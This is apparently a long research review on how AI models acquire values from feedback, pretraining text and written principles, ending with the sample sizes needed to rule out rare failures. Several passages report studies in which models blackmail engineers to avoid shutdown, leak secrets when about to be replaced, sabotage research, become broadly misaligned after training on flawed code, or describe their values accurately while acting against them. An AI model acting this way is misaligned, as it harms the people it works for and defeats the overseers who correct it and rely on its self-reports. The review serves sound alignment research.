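Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, simulated caregiver feedback more realistically than a Llama model does, by using transcripts of conversations between children and caregivers. They trained separate reward models to predict how a caregiver would respond to what a child said, such as whether the caregiver would reuse the child's sentence pattern. They then used each reward model to train small language models that had already learned from up to 10 million words of speech to children, and checked how often the sentences these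 models produced were grammatical.

| Caregiver's response that earned a reward | Change after 1 million words of pretraining | Change after 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence pattern ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Shows understanding ("okay") rather than confusion ("huh?") | +3.3 points | +2.4 points (not statistically reliable) |
| Sounds warm or excited ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 points | −3.1 points |
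| Stays on the child's topic | −9.2 points | −6.1 points |

The results make sense given what each response depends on. Adults are more likely to reuse a sentence pattern if it was correct, so rewarding patterns they reuse favours correct grammar. They stay on topic when the child speaks well, but also when they repeat a faulty sentence in corrected form. Liu and colleagues suggest that these corrections led the reward model to favour mistakes. Warmth has little to do with grammar, though rewarding it led the models to produce longer sentences.

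None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on tests of whether a model prefers the correct sentence in a pair. An artificial reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did improve the scores, so the training method could work in principle. Caregivers' reactions seem to have changed what the models said without giving them grammatical knowledge that they could apply elsewhere. The tests may also cover the wrong mistakes, since they overlap only partly with the errors children make when speaking.

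The 2025 BabyLM competition gives a broader comparison, because it had a track for models that learn from a teacher. Charpentier and colleagues report that four teams entered ten models. The storytelling model won with an average of 54.4 on the language tasks, and the organisers' interactive model, whose teacher corrected its writing, scored 54.1. A plain GPT-2 trained only on the text scored higher, at 55.4, although the storytelling model resembled human learners slightly more closely. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction isn't yet as effective as pretraining on natural text. The organisers dropped the separate track for 2026, partly because it attracted so few entries, but Choshen and colleagues still allow entrants to use a teacher.

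The competition counts the words a teacher passes on but not the words it learned from, so all these comparisons leave out most of the teacher's training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the model's judgments of stories come from that training. Little of what it learned can reach the student through scores alone, but much more can when it rewrites the student's sentences. A parent's corrections also draw on a lifetime of learning, so the omission doesn't make the experiments unfair as models of childhood. But if a student needs less text because it has a teacher, its results don't show that so little text is enough by itself.

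### Would feedback about norms work better?

No published experiment seems to have used interaction to teach norms to a model trained on a child's amount of text. The results for grammar could overstate or understate how much interaction would help with norms. Parents correct conduct far more directly than grammar. Their tone of voice, which was useless for grammar in Liu and colleagues' experiment, also differs depending on whether a child has caused harm or made a mess. A reward model that learned from parents' reactions to conduct would therefore have a much clearer signal than one that learned from their reactions to grammar.

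But child-scale models may know too little about the world to understand such feedback. The storytelling experiment suggests that feedback builds on abilities a model already has.

An experiment could compare students that received only verdicts with students that also received reasons, and test both on kinds of harm the teacher had never mentioned. Choshen and colleagues report that some students' hate speech in the 2025 competition made it difficult to keep a conversation with the teacher going. This was an accidental opportunity to test whether a teacher's disapproval could teach the students to stop. Cleaning the training text was a sensible response, but it left that question unanswered.

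## Can a pretrained model take on values from a few examples?

The small models in the storytelling experiments had to process tens of millions of words before a teacher's feedback helped them much. A full-size model has processed trillions of words, including accounts of quarrels, apologies and court cases, before it receives any feedback. It may therefore already represent kindness, honesty and spite, so that feedback only has to select which of these it should act on. If so, pretraining provides the inductive bias that a child gets from biology or caregivers.

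Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a current version of this hypothesis. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, because it has to predict what a villain, a nurse or a bored teenager would say next. Post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. This resembles Bayesian learning, with characters in place of rules:

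P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

The formula shows why a few examples might be enough, although training doesn't literally calculate it. If one character is far more likely than the others to have produced the examples, the model should settle on that character quickly and then behave as that character would in situations the examples never covered. The formula also implies that a few bad examples could just as easily select a bad character.

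### A thousand examples

The best-known early evidence is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), in which researchers at Meta trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the demonstrations from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. People rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65 per cent. *LIMA* proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

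The study hardly tested values, however. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 in which the user meant harm, and it did worse when the user only hinted at the harm. That is a lot to get from 13 examples, but failing four in ten malicious requests would be too much for a commercial product.

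Later work narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that 1,000 maths problems improved a Llama 3 model's maths far more than LIMA's 1,000 general examples did, so the content of the examples matters as well as their style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of a trained model's behaviour could come from adjusting only the last step, where the model turns its internal state into a choice of words. Adjusting that step made answers safer and less toxic, but did not match the trained model at maths or truthfulness. Safe behaviour may therefore be among the easiest things to add to a pretrained model, but it may also be easy to teach a model to refuse requests while barely changing its values.

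Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague word "superficial" with a measurement. They define how complex a task is, for someone who already has a given model, as follows:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ to score at least δ on T

Here T is the task, δ is the required score and θ is the model's parameters. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the parameters. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model solved 72.2 per cent of school maths problems. Without such a program, none of the pretrained models solved more than 29.6 per cent.

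If each correction carries at most one bit, a child's 10,000 to 35,000 corrections about harm and fairness could hold more information than that program. But this comparison makes the model look more efficient than it was, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the finished program and left out the examples and trial runs they used to find it. Gaining the last few points, to reach 78.4 per cent, also took a program about 275 times as long. The main experiments tested maths, translation and following instructions, which a computer can score, so the study doesn't show how many bits it takes to specify a value.

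A short program can do so much because it refers to things the model already contains. A commenter on the essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* gives the example of elephants. A model may have a single internal direction, meaning a pattern of activity, that stands for "elephant", and one number can then set how strongly that pattern is active. An alien who had never heard of elephants would learn nothing from that number, and a number for goodness would likewise be useless to a model that had no concept of goodness.

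### Do human-like concepts help?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner picks up people's values more easily if it judges similarity as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People judged how similar the actions were and rated each one from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including honesty, fairness and compassion. The researchers also got similarity judgements of the same actions from 20 language models. They measured how human-like each model was by the rank correlation between its judgements and people's, which is 1 if both rank all the pairs of actions in the same order.

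A simple learning program then used one model's similarities to predict how people would rate an action:

predicted rating = α₁ × (similarity to action 1) + α₂ × (similarity to action 2) + …

The α's are weights that the program fits to the ratings it has received so far. Suppose it gets a low rating for stealing sweets. It will also avoid stealing a bicycle if it treats that as similar, but if it treats buying sweets as more similar, it will learn to avoid buying them.

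The program had 1,000 turns. On each turn it chose one of ten actions and received that action's average human rating, with a little noise. It could practise on only 25 of the 50 actions. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 without any further feedback. The table shows how the results correlated with how human-like the similarities were:

| Quality the program learned | Correlation with average rating on new actions | Correlation with number of bad choices while learning |
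|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.19 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The more human-like the similarities were, the better the choices among new actions, for every quality except difficulty, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find hard. The correlation was stronger when Wynn and colleagues looked only at similarities between practised and new actions, reaching 0.77 for morality. This makes sense, since the learner uses those similarities to apply what it has learned to new actions.

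The evidence that human-like concepts make learning safer is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the more human-like models led to slightly more bad choices during practice. The benefit was much clearer in a cruder comparison, where a program that used people's own similarity judgements made about 38 immoral choices in 1,000 turns, while one that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were equally long made 594.

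A thousand turns on 25 actions is an average of 40 tries at each, so this isn't learning from a few examples. The study is better evidence about how far feedback carries over to new cases. But in a separate simulation with invented moral scores, programs with more accurate measures of how similar actions are settled on the best actions sooner. Pretraining could likewise reduce the feedback a model needs by giving it a human-like sense of which actions are similar.

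### Teaching the reasons

A developer could also write down its principles and train a model on text that explains them, as Anthropic does with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether explanations change what a model learns from examples. They first trained two copies of a Llama model on documents about an imaginary set of principles, which included preferences for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other's to a love of American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed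 these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

The cheese conversations, like a father's scolding over the tower of bricks, fit more than one rule. The documents gave each model a bias that determined which rule it learned. A parent who explains the scolding by saying "because he worked hard on it" may give a child a similar bias.

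Li and colleagues then tested a situation closer to real use. In a fictional company, a model that handles email discovers that it is about to be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secrets. Training on 41 million tokens of documents about the principles, followed by ordinary conversations that showed them in practice, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither stage alone reduced the rate nearly as much. Training on the documents first also meant that the second stage needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach similar results.

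One of Li and colleagues' comparison methods came from OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant written policy and reason about it before answering. They copied only its first stage, in which the model imitates examples of such reasoning, so their experiment doesn't test OpenAI's full method, which adds reinforcement learning. Imitation alone left harmful actions at 48 per cent in the first model and 14 per cent in the second. With enough examples, however, the second model did about as well without the documents as with them.

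Explaining rules didn't clearly work better than making them more detailed. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third, which was as long as the second, split them into many smaller rules. Adding reasons and splitting the rules both reduced harmful behaviour, but reasons were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify harm. One model did this 20 per cent of the time with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the smaller rules and 2 per cent with the reasons.

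In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between demonstrating good behaviour and explaining it. They used similar tests, in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very like those in the tests, but this reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples made the same choice and also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

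An even smaller set of examples looked nothing like the tests. In each one, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, bad behaviour rose to 19 per cent. Rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, so this doesn't prove that the reasons in the advice alone made the difference. But it fits the idea that an explanation gives the reasons for acting well, which a demonstration leaves open.

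People individually judged few, if any, of these examples. Models wrote the documents, dilemmas and answers, while people mainly contributed the list of principles and the instructions for turning them into training text. Forty-one million tokens is within the range of language a child encounters, and someone could read the principles in an afternoon. However, the models that wrote the text and those trained on it had already been pretrained, and some had also been post-trained.

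### Text about how AI systems behave

A model also learns from pretraining what people expect of AI systems, and many of the stories in its training text are about machines that turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One received ordinary web text, and another received the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added artificial documents that made up about 1 per cent of the total. These showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it dilemmas with two options, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what its developers or users would want).

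| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The improvement from good examples carried over to dilemmas the documents didn't cover, and it persisted after post-training. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model given ordinary text.

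A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the 45 per cent may reflect the lack of a firm tendency more than a bad one. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. The good examples amounted to 5.5 billion tokens, about 200 times the number of words a four-year-old has heard.

After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI systems surprisingly made better choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train away from it. Similarly, a child has to know what lying is before "don't lie" can help her.

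Other researchers have found smaller or less reliable effects. OpenAI tested the idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefits tended to disappear when the model went on to learn reasoning, and that more realistic tests showed no clear improvement. Anthropic got better results when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AI systems behaving admirably. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. One batch of the stories came to 30 million tokens, about as much language as a four-year-old has heard.

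### A few bad examples

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws. The models also started behaving badly in ways unrelated to programming, such as giving harmful advice and deceiving people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses the control experiment, in which Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broader bad behaviour disappeared, so the code itself can't have been the cause.

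The formula about characters explains this. To use invented numbers, suppose a well-meaning programmer hides a security flaw in one program out of 100, and a malicious one does so in half of them. Each flawed program then makes the malicious character 50 times as likely relative to the well-meaning one, so four of them would outweigh initial odds of a million to one. But if a teacher has asked for flawed code, both programmers would write it, so the examples don't change the odds. The persona study also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the model more broadly misaligned. The same reasoning makes this unsurprising, because someone who gives bad advice on several unrelated subjects probably means harm.

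The study also provides more direct evidence that the bad character was already there. The researchers identified a small set of internal directions that were present before any fine-tuning and common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. When they blocked these directions throughout training, the rate of broad misalignment was zero instead of 27.7 per cent. Strengthening the same directions in a model that had received no bad training raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent.

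Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such characters. Using the features that caused misalignment, they found stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers made from the same material did. Stories about a villain apparently affect a model much less than examples of a villain's answers.

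Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains lasted when users pressured them. So if a model can acquire values from a few examples, developers need to choose those examples very carefully. A small batch of bad data can evidently change something like a model's whole character, whereas a parent's single bad day is unlikely to change a child's.

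### How much moral judgement is in the pretraining text?

The main objection to all this evidence is that none of these models learned values from a few examples, because they had already read an enormous amount of human moral judgement in novels, news reports, advice columns and arguments between strangers. The examples may only have completed a very slow process of learning that began with that reading.

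For a rough idea of how large this hidden input could be, suppose that pretraining text contains one moral judgement per 100,000 words, or about one per novel. Ten trillion words would then contain 100 million judgements. That is roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times the number of corrections about harm and fairness that an American child receives by the age of four, and 130 times the highest estimate for reactions and instructions of every kind.

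The assumed rate of one moral judgement per 100,000 words is probably far too low. At that rate, the 27 million words that a four-year-old has heard would contain only 270 judgements, but observers' counts imply at least 10,000 corrections about harm and fairness alone, or one per 2,700 words. If written text also had one judgement per 2,700 words, ten trillion words would contain 3.7 billion.

Unlike a correction, a judgement in a novel is normative input rather than feedback, and the model can't ask the author what she meant. But children also learn by overhearing, and a learner with billions of examples needs to learn only a little from each. LIMA's 13 refusals suggest that a model which has already had far more moral guidance than a child may need very little extra from its developers. They are therefore no evidence that a learner could manage with only as much as a child gets. Needing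 few extra judgements still matters to developers, who have to pay for them but get the ones in novels as part of the text they would use anyway.

To separate the two, someone would have to remove moral judgement from the pretraining text and then see how many examples the model needed. Tice's team did a small version of this when they removed discussion of AI. Removing moral judgement would be much harder, because even if a filter deleted every advice column, ordinary words such as "bully", "theft" and "generous" would still carry a judgement.

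The judgements in pretraining text also conflict, so post-training has to select among rival outlooks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied this with American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models on eleven mixtures, from no Democratic answers to nothing else, and measured the result as:

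agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

A model that copied its training mixture would score 0.7 after training on 70 per cent Democratic answers. When the models answered directly, they favoured the majority side more strongly than their training mixture did. Letting them reason before answering mostly removed this exaggeration. Their answers to questions they hadn't trained on also moved towards the majority, though less strongly. We would expect this if the examples partly select an outlook that pretraining had already formed, since merely memorising the answers wouldn't change a model's answers to other questions.

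Selection is not always easy to reverse. A second round of imitation training on an evenly balanced mixture brought the models back to the middle, whatever their starting point, but direct preference optimization left them close to where they were. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the preference data developers commonly use has little effect on the values a model has already learned from demonstrations, because the two answers in each pair usually express much the same values. A developer could therefore collect a million comparisons and still give the model hardly any information about right and wrong. When the researchers made the two answers differ more in their values, preference training could change the model's values considerably.

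### Does the model hold the values or only know them?

Someone who has read 100 million moral judgements should be very good at predicting what people will condemn, but a con artist is good at this too. Some four-year-olds know that stealing is wrong and still expect a thief to feel happy. It is similarly unclear what a pretrained model does with its moral knowledge when a standard gets in the way of a goal.

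Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. The clerk could follow either a Charter that shares the work fairly among qualified crews or a policy of always choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter and then on 8,192 sample decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. In new cases where the fair crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time.

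The team then repeated the experiment, but in 164 of the 8,192 sample decisions (2 per cent), the clerk passed over the fair crew for a cheaper one. The resulting model followed the Charter in only 13 per cent of new cases. In conversation, though, it hardly differed from the first model. It still described the Charter's rules correctly, and its stated preference was still to follow them rather than make a profit.

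All 164 decisions that distinguished the two policies favored profit, and the other 8,028 fitted both, so a sensible learner would take notice of the 164. That makes the result somewhat less alarming than it sounds. It is more worrying that the model's description of its own values didn't change when its decisions did, because anyone who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

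The first model kept to the Charter even when the fair crew was much more expensive, but the second became more likely to abandon it as the price rose.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents even without any conflicting examples. The researchers saw another model trained this way quote the Charter in its written reasoning, use it to narrow down the options and then choose the cheapest crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The documents also did little for rules that no sample decision had illustrated. One large model followed these 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model not trained on any text about the Charter. The experiments covered one simple, invented setting, mostly with a single training run for each condition, and AI companies may have better methods. But the gap between 90 and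 13 per cent is too large for small differences between runs to explain.

Real models have shown the same split. In one of the blackmail tests that Kutasov and colleagues describe, a model reasoned that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called the situation an ethical grey area and decided to use the affair to avoid being shut down. It evidently knew how people would judge the act. Models that Anthropic trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that they learned some of the constitution as facts about somebody else.

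A model may act on its values and still lose them later. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues, which found that a little further training can undo what earlier fine-tuning taught, including safe behaviour, while habits from pretraining last much longer. Further training can weaken values even when that isn't its aim. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers used added documents to give a model compassion for animals. Training it to be helpful then removed much of that compassion, though training it to write code did not.

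Anthropic's own results were more encouraging than those of the shipping experiment. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The results probably differed because Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, in line with the constitution, whereas the invented clerk's later training either favoured profit or did nothing to favour the Charter.

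## How much human oversight does each explanation imply?

The researchers who built the shipping clerk had to specify its values, instil them through training and check whether it had learned them. Human oversight of any AI system involves these three jobs, and everything people supply for them makes up the oversight signal. One job can require much more human input than another. For *Constitutional AI*, people supplied only 16 principles to specify harmlessness and no verdicts on harm to instil it, but they gave thousands of verdicts to check the results.

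Parents do all three jobs at once. A mother who says "don't hit your brother" tells her daughter the rule, gives her a reason to follow it and will probably see within the hour whether it worked. But few parents write down what their child should value, because the people around them already share most of the norms. And no parent tries to establish how often a daughter will hurt someone over the next 40 years. The counts of praise and correction therefore mostly measure how much feedback goes into instilling values. If a machine could learn from 10,000 corrections, its developers would still have to decide what to correct and test whether the lesson had worked. They would also have to choose the corrections more carefully, because each mistake does more damage when there are fewer of them.

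### If inborn biases do the work

If children need little feedback because evolution gave them the right biases, a machine without those biases needs either a substitute for them or more feedback. By the sample-size bound for learning, a learner that lacks 1,000 bits of human bias would need about 14,000 more random examples to keep its error rate at 5 per cent, which a developer could easily collect.

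The amount of feedback needed could also be much higher. Byrnes estimates that describing people's inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code. A thousand lines of 40 characters hold up to 320,000 bits, and the bound would then require about 4.4 million examples, three times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. Code is repetitive, so the real number of bits is probably much lower, and well-chosen examples provide more information than random ones.

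Feedback may also be unable to give a machine the motivation to behave well. The bound concerns learning which acts are wrong, but Byrnes worries that a machine without an approval reward will follow rules only when it might be caught. If he is right, developers would have to build in such a reward or watch the machine whenever it could gain by misbehaving.

This explanation would be weakened if a machine with no built-in social rewards kept its rules even when they significantly hindered its goals and it had good reason to think nobody would find out, and if it continued to do so after further training. Language models are an imperfect test because they learn by imitating people who do have those rewards. Evidence that ordinary experience can create the biases would also count against the explanation, because developers could then supply that experience.

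### If interaction does the work

If children learn quickly because caregivers respond well, developers should pay people to give prompt feedback, explain their reasons and answer the learner's own questions, rather than to supply a million verdicts in advance.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measures how much less feedback a model might need if the feedback comes promptly and the questions are chosen well. The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between two answers. In the ordinary method, the starting model writes all the answers, and its training begins only after all the choices have been collected. In their online method, they updated the model after every 64 choices, so the feedback always concerned answers it was currently likely to give.

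Their best method also selected which answers to compare. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the winner of every possible pair. The program then selected the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, for example, it would select "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

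With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the ordinary one with 200,000. Prompt updates and better questions both helped. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with this method would match a billion with the ordinary one, but they tested the ordinary method only up to about 200,000 choices, so the projection extends its curve 5,000-fold. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, made all the choices in place of people and also scored the finished models. The tenfold reduction therefore applies to learning the reward model's preferences, on prompts that ranged from coding to reading comprehension. Real people may be inconsistent in ways the reward model isn't.

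Giving reasons can also reduce the amount of feedback needed. *LILO* (2025) describes a system that looks for the option a decision-maker would like best, and reports that one written statement can be worth more than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. But writing takes longer than choosing, and a message that takes two minutes to write saves no time over a dozen comparisons at ten seconds each.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) avoids this problem by counting minutes of human time instead of messages. After 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on preferences performed considerably better than one trained on simpler labels. But preferences alone had no obvious effect on safety, which the researchers measured by how often the agent strayed onto grass. After 40 minutes, only the method that also asked people to justify their preferences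 stood out. Unlike a preference, which shows only which attempt was better, a justification can identify the grass as the problem. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) similarly adds written reasons to comparisons to stop a reward model from relying on features that happen to accompany good behaviour.

Other experiments cast doubt on the value of choosing questions. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of up to seven billion parameters, which were trained to be harmless, helpful and good at following instructions. It compared training on pairs of answers chosen by a measure of uncertainty with training on pairs chosen at random, and found almost no difference in how often judges preferred the resulting models. Choosing by uncertainty also made each round of training take about 20 times as long. The paper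 suggests that pretraining has already taught these models so much that any reasonable sample is enough. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the chosen examples correlated with how well a model then translated. The order of the examples and their interaction with pretraining data mattered more.

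These results count against the idea that a learner gains much by requesting feedback on whatever it is most unsure of. They don't show that timing is unimportant, because in Oh and colleagues' experiment both the random and the chosen pairs came from the current model.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found a similar problem and a possible solution. They had 30 models answer each prompt and used an AI judge instead of human annotators. Training on the most uncertain pairs raised a model's average test score by 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs. Training on pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other raised it by 12 to 13 points, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match reward models trained on the complete data set without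 active selection.

Easy comparisons teach more, even though a predictable verdict carries little information, because the model also learns from the text of the two answers. The highest average score, a gain of 13.7 points, came from pairs that nobody judged. The researchers labelled these pairs by model size, as Olmo 3's developers did. But this method was much worse than random pairs for training a reward model, so it's a poor way to teach a model to judge unfamiliar answers.

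Nobody seems to have run the best test of the interaction explanation, which would compare two groups of models given the same amount of human time. One group would get explained corrections soon after its answers, and the other would get a batch of unexplained verdicts on old answers. If both groups learned values equally well, timing and reasons would matter much less than this explanation implies.

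### If pretraining does the work

If a pretrained model already understands most of what people value, its developers need human judgements only where that understanding is wrong or incomplete. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to find those places automatically. A general-purpose language model labelled every pair of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They kept the labels that the reward model strongly agreed with, reversed those it strongly disagreed with, and had people judge the doubtful pairs in between. Then they retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

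With 6 to 7 per cent of the usual number of human labels, the data became about as accurate as if people had labelled all of it. For a dataset the size of Anthropic's, which has 162,000 comparisons, that would mean roughly 10,000 human judgements. This is close to the lower estimate of how many corrections about harm and fairness a child receives by age four.

However, the method finds mistakes by looking for labels that don't fit the general pattern. If the language model's labels consistently favoured flattering answers, the reward model would learn the same bias and give the bad labels high confidence. People check fewer than 0.1 per cent of the pairs in that high-confidence group, so catching the bias depends heavily on how carefully they check.

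In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025), who work on advertising at Google, reported a much larger reduction in training data with real human experts. They wanted models to recognise advertisements that break the company's rules, such as clickbait. A model first labelled the advertisements, and the researchers then sent experts very similar ones that it had labelled differently. These are borderline cases, like the pats of the cat that a child is unsure about.

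Each model's score is its agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with 3.25 billion parameters scored 0.36 on an easier task after training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, and 0.56 after training on about 450 expert labels. On a harder task, 250 expert labels raised the score from 0.23 to 0.38. The experts scored about 0.8 against one another, so the models were still far from matching them.

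The experts' labels were also more consistent than the crowd's and included a much larger share of bad advertisements, so the choice of cases can't explain all of the improvement. Krause and Chang say that expert agreement needs to be above 0.8 for the method to work reliably, which would be hard to achieve on many moral questions. A smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, gained almost nothing from the expert labels. That fits the idea that a learner needs enough prior knowledge to use a few good examples, although the two models differed in size as well as knowledge.

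When the feedback signal is small, the pretraining text also determines much of a model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues think this explains why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in tests. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of conversations, so it hardly covered situations in which they used tools and acted independently. In those situations, the models seem to have relied on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the safety training's effect was specific to the Claude character. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped considerably, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

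Training on written principles can reduce the number of examples further, as Li and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove this dependence on earlier text. The clearest evidence against the pretraining explanation would be a model that needed no more feedback after its developers had removed most moral judgement from its pretraining text. It would also count against the explanation if stronger pretrained models needed just as many human judgements as weaker ones, or if models regularly stopped following values they had learned from a few examples when doing so had drawbacks.

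### What checking costs

Krause and Chang used about 250 expert labels to train a model for the harder task and another 150 to test it, so more than a third of the experts' work went into testing. Those 150 labels were enough to measure general agreement but far too few to detect rare failures.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each test. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, we need enough tests to make this chance at most 5 per cent:

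(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because no failures in n tests puts the failure rate below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a run of successful operations that a technique is safe. The table applies the rule to a model, assuming that a person needs 30 seconds to judge each test. The last column gives the failures per day if the model answers a billion queries a day and fails at a rate of exactly 3/n.

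| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Human reading time | Failures per billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25,000 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25 million hours | 1 |

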